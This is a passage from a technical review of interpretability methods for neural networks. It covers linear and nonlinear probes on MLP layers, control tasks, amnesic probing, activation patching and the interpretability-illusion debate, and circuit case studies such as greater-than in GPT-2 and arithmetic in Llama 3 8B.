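A probe can be accurate on an MLP's output even if the MLP contributed nothing, because the property may already have been readable from the MLP's input. Training a second probe on the input helps distinguish these cases. Suppose the IOI test prompts are split evenly between two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. If accuracy rises from 55% at the input to 96% at the output, the MLP probably made the property linearly readable. If it rises from 94% to 96%, a difference of four prompts in a test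 set of 200, the property was already linearly readable from the input.

In the first case the layer has changed the form of the information, not added to it. Imagine that the input contains two numbers, *s* and *t*, each +1 or −1 with all four combinations equally common, and that the label is whether they match. Logistic regression on *s* and *t* gives both a weight of zero and does no better than guessing. Two hidden neurons are enough to change that:

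$$n_1 = \max(0,\, s+t), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\, -s-t)$$

The sum $n_1 + n_2$ is 2 when the numbers match and 0 when they don't, so a linear probe on the neurons is always right.

The output probe should be trained on the MLP output alone, not on the residual stream after the layer. The stream still contains what was there before the MLP, so a probe trained on it could score 94% even if the MLP added nothing relevant.

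Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, made a similar comparison in models that forecast quantities such as electricity use, though they probed the running representation after each sub-layer. In PatchTST, which takes in 16 time points per token, probes of the initial embedding identified whether the values rose or fell with 94.9% to 99.9% accuracy. Probes of the same embedding were only 27.7% to 54.9% accurate on three properties that depend on squared values, such as the variance, where chance was 25%. The first layer's MLP raised accuracy on these three properties by 20.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.4 for attention.

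This fits the mathematics, because the embedding is a linear map plus a constant and a linear probe can't square its inputs. A nonlinear probe reached its maximum accuracy at the embedding, so the information was already there. The gain varied a lot between datasets and was only 3.8 points on one of them. A gain also doesn't show that the model uses the property in its forecasts.

### Baselines

An accuracy of 82% is unimpressive if 80% of the prompts have the same label. A probe has to beat the *majority baseline*, which is the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. Kim and Kim set aside one of their tasks, identifying the strongest frequency band, because one band was the strongest so often that the probe on the embedding only matched this baseline.

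A second baseline classifies the text without using the model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) compares one of its probes with a classifier that uses only weighted word counts, and requires the probe to score at least 10 points higher.

Researchers can also train the same probe on an untrained model for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were distinguishable from those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

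The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because random layers preserve a word's identity, which is a good predictor of its part of speech. The comparison therefore measures what training added beyond that information.

Which weights are randomised also matters. Another experiment in the paper kept the trained word embeddings of Pythia-160M, randomised only the later layers, and predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers explained clearly more than the random ones.

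### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If "store" is a noun in every training sentence, a probe that recognises the word can label it correctly without any information about grammar. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising words. They then defined

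$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from BiLSTMs. The table gives results for its first layer, in per cent for the accuracies and percentage points for selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
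| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. The large nonlinear probe can also learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can change a comparison between layers too. A linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but with higher selectivity (31.4). A probe on an untrained network over ELMo's word embeddings reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. By accuracy alone, the second layer seems barely better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so probes there have to rely more on what the model has learned about grammar.

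A control task only works if the test words also appear in training. If an IOI test set contains only new names, a probe trained on a random label for each name would score at chance on it, however much the probe could memorise. Measuring selectivity in that case requires a second split whose training and test sets share names.

The control also has to rule out simpler signals that could explain the probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the paper's main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama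 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used a control task to reject six apparent probing successes. The probes had to predict an object's colour, and the right colour was among their top ten answers more than 82% of the time. They did this by relying on how common each answer was.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they always give a word the same label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for a control task, which makes the task quite unlike a real language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure includes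 the probe's complexity as well as its errors, and avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can compute a property that the model never computed. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks. Each input contained three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first task required *a* mod 29 and *b* mod 31, and the second required *a* mod 29 and *c* mod 23. Linear and nonlinear probes both found the two remainders that each task required. The nonlinear probes also reliably found the remainder that the task didn't require, while the linear probes generally did not. The nonlinear probes probably computed this remainder themselves from traces of the unused number in the residual stream.

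Linear probes miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes on a model's activations before it starts writing to predict whether it will answer correctly. Nonlinear probes were mostly no better than linear ones, but for the open model GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning, they raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.76 on one measure. When the probes predicted the model's success rate instead, the nonlinear ones lost more accuracy than the linear ones at high reasoning.

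For MLP layers, a linear probe is the better default. A strong enough nonlinear probe could decode the property equally well from the layer's input and output, which would make comparing the two uninformative. If a linear probe fails, a small nonlinear probe with a control task can be used to check whether the information is there in another form.

### Probes that use only a few neurons

An ordinary probe spreads its weights over thousands of neurons, so it is hard to tell which ones represent the property. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to *k* neurons and looked for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Testing every combination of neurons is impractical, since a layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.8 billion sets of three. They first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes.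 Then they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until *k* remained. For small *k*, they also used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set.

Using probes limited to a single neuron (*k* = 1), *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond only to French text or to Go code. In the early layers, many neurons almost perfectly distinguished a compound such as "social security" from phrases containing only one of the two words, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases.

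The explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, so a layer can't have a separate neuron for each one, but it can use combinations of neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and for 100 other phrases, and "social security" is the only phrase they share. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. This works because only one two-token phrase can end at a given position. In a real model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other token pairs they observed.

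This is consistent with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because a neuron may respond to hundreds of things but can look specialised on a narrow set of test sentences that contains few of them. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

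A probe may need several neurons to detect a property even without superposition. For example, the property "athlete" may be spread over neurons that each respond to athletes in one sport. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish this case from superposition, because only one of the sports neurons should respond to a given athlete.

Sparse probes can also leave out neurons that matter. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe that uses as few neurons as possible needs only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the neurons already found and training again to find the duplicates.

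## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Even when a probe passes every control, later components may not read the property it finds, and the output may not depend on it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a case of this in BERT. A linear probe on the model's final representation of a word could tell whether the word ended a phrase 83% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. After they removed the directions the probe relied on, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.3%.

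### Why unused information stays readable

Suppose an attention head writes to the residual stream that "John" has occurred twice, and the name movers read this directly. Some neurons in an MLP layer also respond to this signal. A probe on that MLP would detect the repetition, but the name movers would work just as well without the MLP. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes the same structure in brain recordings, where an unmeasured cause can produce both a decoded signal and a behaviour.

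A probe can also rely on information left over from the input. If the residual stream identifies a number *b*, a probe can learn the square of each value of *b* and so "decode" $b^2$, even if the model never squares *b*.

In June 2026 an independent researcher published tests of the hypothesis that a property is readable from the residual stream if and only if predicting the next token requires it. This is a strict version of the idea that training removes whatever the model doesn't need. The tests covered small transformers in seven domains, including Othello games, Bach's music and routes through cities.

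For each domain, the researcher trained one model on the real sequences, one on sequences with the tokens shuffled within each sequence, and one on sequences with the tokens shuffled across the whole corpus. Probe scores on the shuffled models serve as a baseline. If a probe scores 85% on the real model and 80% on the model trained with within-sequence shuffling, it mostly reads which tokens occur rather than anything that depends on their order.

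For two domains, the researcher committed predictions to a public repository before training:

- **Mazes.** The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the starting cell should be hard to read late in the path. The researcher predicted that probe accuracy would exceed that of an untrained model by at most 0.10. The gap was 0.15.
- **Web-server logs.** After the maze result, the researcher allowed an exception for information that attention copies forward from a fixed place in the input. This correctly predicted that the size of a session's first request would be readable (a gap of 0.17). A running count of large responses should not have been readable, because the model would have to compute it without needing it. The gap was 0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position in the session.

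The idea also failed in the other direction, because probes couldn't read a maze distance that should have been readable. These are toy models with nonlinear probes, and the count may have helped prediction in some way the researcher didn't foresee. The log models also predicted shuffled logs as well as real ones, so it is unclear how much they had learned about order. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that information a probe can read is useful to the model.

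### A quotient that doesn't reach the answer

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with an explicit formula, so they could list the likely intermediate values in advance. The model receives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and must output that digit of *N* in base *B*:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 100 is 6 × 16 + 4, so its base-16 digits are 4 at position 0 and 6 at position 1. One way to apply the formula is to compute $B^D$, divide *N* by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by *B*.

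They trained three 10-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base outside the training set. Linear probes on the residual stream found all four values. The table compares the share of variance (R²) explained by the best probe with the share explained by a linear regression on *N*, *B* and *D* themselves.

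| Value | Where the probe did best | Probe | Regression on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Position of *D*, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | Position of *D*, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | Position of *D*, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Untrained networks were a tougher baseline. The intermediate values were already substantially readable there, in some cases almost as well as after training.

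The probes suggest that the model computes the quotient at the position of *D* and sends it to the output positions. To test this, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to *D*. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left it at 91%. When they also blocked it in layer 1, accuracy fell to 35%. The output positions therefore depend mostly on what they read from *D* in the earliest layers.

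The quotient was already readable at that point, so they also tested what information this route carries. They ran a second prompt, took the keys and values at its *D* position, and supplied them to the output positions of the original run in every layer. For example, if the original prompt has *N* = 100, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the answer is 6. Changing *N* to 200 in the second prompt makes the rounded quotient 12, so the original run's answer should change to 12 if the output positions read the quotient.

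When the second prompt differed only in *N*, or only in *B*, the models kept the original answer every time. When it differed only in *D*, they switched to the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. *D* is the only information the output positions take from this route that affects the answer. Consistent with this, a search for a sparse circuit found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D* that meet at the output positions.

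This rules out only one route for the staged calculation. The model may still divide and round at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat didn't analyse in detail. The training data may also have favoured this outcome, because it presented *N*, *B* and *D* in all six orders. A position can receive information only from earlier ones, so the position of *D* had access to both other numbers in only a third of the prompts. A quotient computed there would have been unavailable in the rest.

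Darade and Thorat point out that every position passes through the same weights, so MLP layers that help at the output positions may compute related values elsewhere as a by-product. This may explain why a probe can read the quotient.

### Searching the model's own weights

An ordinary probe adds a new readout to the model. Circuit probing, which Lepori and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead looks for neurons that already separate the values of a variable:

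1. Choose an attention or MLP layer and a variable it might compute.
2. Freeze the model's weights and train a mask that switches off some of the layer's neurons. The training rewards masks under which inputs with the same value produce similar outputs and inputs with different values produce different ones. A penalty keeps the selected set small.
3. Classify new outputs by their nearest neighbour, using one example of each value.
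4. Ablate the selected neurons and measure how well the model does the task.

One test of this used a small transformer that computes $(a^2 + b) \bmod 113$, which requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Linear and nonlinear probes decoded $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, but circuit probing reached only 54.9%. Recognising *b* itself would already give about 50%, because two values of *b* share each square and the classifier sees an example of only one of them.

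Ordinary probes and circuit probing also gave different results for when the model learned $a^2$. The model memorised its training examples first and generalised well only between epochs 10,000 and 17,500. Ordinary probes decoded $a^2$ perfectly almost from the start, while circuit probing improved gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. The gradual improvement is consistent with a mechanism that forms during training, whereas the ordinary probes may have succeeded early by decoding information left over from the input.

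As a causal check, Lepori and colleagues swapped parts of the activations between inputs and tested whether the output changed as it would if the model used each variable. Like circuit probing, this test indicated that the model used $a^2$ but not $b^2$.

One model was trained on two tasks. Both tasks need one shared remainder, and each also needs a remainder of its own. Ablating the circuit that circuit probing found for the second task's own remainder left accuracy at 48% on the first task and 5% on the second. Erasing the same remainder from the residual stream reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 5%. Circuit probing could therefore separate computations that erasure could not.

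The method has its own limitations. Ablating the neurons selected for $b^2$ also ruined performance, although those neurons didn't compute $b^2$, so step 4 means little unless step 3 succeeds. In GPT-2 small, the method found neurons in layer 6's attention that help match a verb to its subject, but it found no such circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Lepori and colleagues warn that the method can't yet show that a real-world model does not compute something.

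### Removing the probe's direction

Researchers who have already trained a probe can intervene on the direction it uses. Let $\hat w$ be the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, and $\mu$ the average MLP activations over a reference distribution. Then

$$n' = n - \big((n - \mu)\cdot \hat w\big)\,\hat w$$

sets the activations to their average along that direction and leaves everything else alone. The researchers run the rest of the model on $n'$ and measure the change in the logit difference. This is mean ablation of a single direction.

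Removing the directions that one probe finds is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the same property in other directions. In *amnesic probing*, Elazar and colleagues repeat the removal until no linear probe does better than the majority baseline. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions to measure how much damage any removal of that size would do. As a second control, they give the correct labels back to the model and retrain its last step to test whether the loss of the property explains the damage.

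They applied this to BERT's final representations, from which the intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
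| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing dimensions. But BERT's representation has only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves little information of any kind.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of them, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the original method gave no evidence that the model used those properties. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, calculated from the class averages. Removing the 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT still appears to use grammatical relations, but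 the drop is about 15 percentage points instead of 87.

Removing a property more carefully can't separate it from other properties when they depend on each other. Lepori and colleagues used LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. In the $a^2 + b$ model, LEACE still made $b^2$ look necessary, because erasing $b^2$ also erases *b*.

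*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties). An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, so the paper combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They listed the features most aligned with the probe and the features to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Only about 12% were on both lists.

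Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when features were selected on half the statements and tested on the rest, at 12.2% versus 8.5%. This supports the finding that shared features affect the answers more, but it doesn't show that the probe-only features are irrelevant.

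### Moving activations along the direction

Instead of deleting the information, researchers can add to it:

$$n' = n + \alpha \hat w$$

If later components read the direction, raising and lowering *α* should move the logit difference in opposite ways. The effect should also be larger than that of a random vector of the same length.

Directions found by accurate probes sometimes have little effect on a model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on four models to decode which broader category a term belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but the decoded directions had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. Probe accuracy also may not show where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes on the full activations of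 Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, reached ceiling accuracy in every layer, but intervening had the largest effect in layer 5.

A large effect can also be misleading, because a big enough push can produce values that the model never reaches on normal prompts. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, *z* − 10), and *z* stays between −3 and 3 on normal prompts, so the neuron always outputs zero. Adding 12 to *z* can switch the neuron on. If the neuron happens to raise the logit of "Mary", the direction appears to control the answer, even though the neuron normally plays no part in the task.

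Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions, including shifts along the difference between two class averages, move activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this harmless for many claims if later layers don't respond to the unnatural part, but misleading if it activates a normally inactive pathway. Keeping *α* within the natural difference between the two classes reduces the risk.

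### Swapping the decoded part between prompts

Researchers can avoid choosing *α* by taking the value along a direction *v* from another prompt. If *v* has length one, patching from prompt *A* into prompt *B* gives

$$n_B' = n_B + \big((n_A - n_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The value along *v* is now one the model actually produces, but its combination with the rest of $n_B$ may still be new, which can create an effect the model doesn't normally have.

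*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is connected to the output but always zero.

When the input is 1, patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the input, hasn't changed. The two inputs differ along the patched direction only because of the disconnected first unit, and the patch changes the output only by activating the dormant second unit.

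This can easily happen in MLP activations, because $W_{out}$ discards most of their dimensions. Makelov and colleagues looked for it in the IOI task. They trained a direction in the activations of layer 8's MLP, for which Wang and colleagues had found no significant role, so that patching the direction would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the name movers pick up the position signal.

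| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part $W_{out}$ discards | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers' queries can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

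A fall above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction had a sizeable effect, but most of that effect vanished without the part of the direction that can't reach the output. Patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

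### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations vary with the input, and some of that variation will naturally fall in directions that $W_{out}$ discards. They consider this a property of the model's geometry rather than an error in the method.

They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit does carry the input. But if you remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output and patch along what remains, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5. This calculation doesn't rescale the remaining vector to length one, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5. The misleading direction then also gives 5, because the output depends on only one direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in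 this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there.

On GPT-2 small, the two groups disagree more about the metric than about the facts. Wu and colleagues see a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for instance when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one can matter without switching it alone. That seems right for IOI, where the intact difference is about 3.5 and a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits.

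Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply force one particular answer.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and also found that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position. For probes on MLP activations, the practical check is to patch the whole layer as well as the probe's direction. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has none, the direction probably doesn't show what the layer normally does. Two parts of the layer could instead carry the signal and cancel exactly, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely.

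### Selective features with small effects

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage workflow that treats anything readable as a candidate until an intervention confirms it. Researchers state in advance what would count as a detection, extract candidate features, test them causally, repeat the tests on altered prompts, and measure how well the features work as monitors.

Munigety applied it to IOI in GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder on the layer 9 residual stream at the last token. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the correct answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated name. Ablating a feature lowered the logit difference on prompts where the corresponding name was the answer. The paper gives the average drop as 0.67 in one place and 0.89 in another. With 15 features ablated at once, the model still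 chose the right name 98% of the time.

Munigety concludes that the features contribute but aren't necessary, and that the model has redundant pathways. The second conclusion goes too far. The ten most selective features are selective for ten different names, so on any one prompt, ablating most of the 15 features removed little.

More selective features also tended to have smaller effects (*r* = −0.56), although with ten features a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Results on reworded prompts show more clearly that a feature can remain a reliable detector while its influence on the output shrinks. The features still detected their names perfectly, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

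### When a probe fails

A linear probe can miss information that later nonlinear layers can extract. So the model could be using the information even if the probe does no better than chance, though Elazar and colleagues assumed it couldn't.

If a linear probe on MLP activations fails despite having enough training data, no linear probe on the MLP output could succeed either. The layer's output alone therefore doesn't encode the property linearly at that position.

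An MLP may supply part of what the model needs even when a probe on its output scores at chance. In the earlier example with two numbers *s* and *t*, a later layer might compute whether they match. If the residual stream already holds *s* and the MLP adds *t*, a probe for "match" on the MLP output scores 50%, yet ablating the MLP would stop the later layer from comparing them.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared linear probes with patching in image transformers trained to count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects strongly changed the model's count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them had no effect.

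## How are the three kinds of evidence combined on a real task?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues described for IOI consists entirely of attention heads, so it shows little about how to combine evidence about heads with evidence about MLPs. Tasks with numbers are more useful because the model has to move the numbers to the position where it predicts and then compute with them. Few studies of such tasks use all three stages in their standard form. Many use path patching or resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and examine single neurons rather than training a probe.

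### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. With so many correct answers, a logit difference between two tokens would not capture the behaviour, so they added up probabilities instead:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

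Here *YY* is the last two digits of the start year, and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit year *y*. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

The first stage was path patching. The replacement activations came from the same prompt with a start year ending in "01", such as 1701. Nearly every two-digit year is later than 01, so a component that normally rules out the years up to 32 stops doing so. The grammar and the century stay the same, so the measurement isolates the effect of the start year's last two digits.

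Hanna and colleagues first patched each component's direct route to the logits at the last position. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with one head in layer 9. An MLP can't read a start year that appears earlier in the sentence, so another component had to move it to the last position. The researchers then patched the routes into each of these MLPs in turn and found six more heads in layers 5 to 8, for a circuit of seven heads and four MLPs.

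The second stage was to examine the attention patterns, which showed that the heads attend from the last position to the two digits of the start year. To see what the heads write, the team used the *logit lens*, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The heads most strongly promoted the start year itself. For a war that began in 1732, that is "32", which is not a correct answer. The heads therefore move the start year to the last position, and the comparison must happen in other components.

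No trained probe appears in the third stage. The logit lens showed that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year, and that MLP 11 raises roughly the next 50. MLP 8 showed no such pattern, although patching had marked it as important. Patching its routes separately explained why:

| MLP layer | Fall in performance, direct route patched | Fall in performance, routes through later MLPs patched |
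|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 mostly prepares material for the MLPs after it, so its own output says little about the answer.

The team then patched the direct route of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. Most had almost no effect, and no single neuron computes greater-than. None could, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the logits, scaled by its activation:

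$$\text{contribution of neuron } k \text{ to year } y = n_k(YY)\, v_k(y)$$

One neuron can raise all the late years, but it takes several together to move the cutoff as the start year changes. Suppose one neuron raises the years above 30 and is active for start years from 30 on, and another does the same for 60. Only the first is active for a start year of 45, but both are active for 70, so the years above 60 get the largest boost. The result is a coarse staircase, and more neurons make the steps finer. In MLP 10, the ten most important neurons produced a rough greater-than operation, and the top 100 or 200 produced a much sharper one.

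To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran most of the model on the "01" prompts and supplied the real prompts only along the circuit's routes. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the intact model's. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model gave more probability to years before the start of the war.

The evidence closest to a probe is the weakest part of the account. In the inputs to the MLPs, and in the outputs of the relevant heads, the start years lie in order along a curve. Ablating the directions that contain this curve hardly changed performance, even though the curve looks like an ideal basis for comparing the years. Using LEACE to remove all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the ordered arrangement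 may not fully explain the ability.

The circuit account explained some of the model's mistakes. Given a war that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model should choose an earlier year, but it chooses a later one. Patching showed that it uses the same circuit to do so. Because the account covers errors as well as successes, it is harder to dismiss as a description fitted to one template.

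### Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the full sequence. The prompts were short arithmetic problems such as "226 – 68 =", with every number a single token. To find the components, the team used resample ablation, replacing activations with those from another problem chosen at random. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one earlier position to the last. Most MLPs mattered, and those in the middle and late layers acted at the last position.

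Mean ablation was used only afterwards, to check the whole circuit. When everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average over arithmetic prompts, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by a rescaled logit of the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer's output, rather than on the MLP activations, to predict the answer from 1,000 possibilities. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 onwards. In those layers the circuit contains MLPs but no attention heads, so the team inferred that the MLPs write the answer. Neither result would support that inference alone, and even together they don't rule out that the answer exists earlier in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

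About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high performance. Many had a recognisable trigger. For example, one neuron was strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. An automated procedure sorted 91% of the top neurons into types like this.

Nikankin and colleagues tested these labels by zero-ablating each neuron type in turn. If a type serves sums with an even first number, for example, removing it should reduce accuracy on those sums more than on others. Accuracy on matching prompts fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on prompts that didn't match. Other types still support the correct answer when one is removed, which helps explain why most answers stayed correct.

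### MLPs that work before the heads

In both of these tasks, heads fetch a number and later MLPs compute with it, but the order can be reversed. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting actors' names into 72 training reviews. One actor appeared only in negative reviews, so the name became a shortcut for predicting that a review was negative.

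They path-patched from reviews with a random name of the same length. Three heads in layers 10 and 11 directly affected the verdict, but no MLP did so significantly. The most important head attended more to the planted name than to random names. These results alone would not have shown the role of the MLPs. When the team patched components through the *values* of these three heads, the early MLPs mattered, above all the first. They think the first MLP adds information about the actor at the name's position, and the late heads carry it to the end.

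Eshuijs and colleagues checked this by inserting the circuit's activations from a run with the planted name into a run with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the damage the name did on positive reviews and 69% of its help on negative ones, so a good part of the shortcut runs outside the circuit.

### Ranks of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are, and a curve of rank 0 has finitely many. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to tell rank 0 from rank 1 using 128 Frobenius traces, which encode how many solutions the curve has modulo different primes.

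Konda trained 50 such models to about 99% accuracy and studied a typical one in detail. Konda compared components by their direct contributions to the logits instead of by ablation. Across the 50 models, the MLP in the second of the two layers (layer 1) contributed 7.5 times as much as an individual head and 3.2 times as much as the MLP in layer 0.

The heads are still necessary. The model predicts from a special token that starts out identical for every curve, so any information the MLP at that token receives about a particular curve must come through attention, and the heads' direct contributions don't include this indirect effect.

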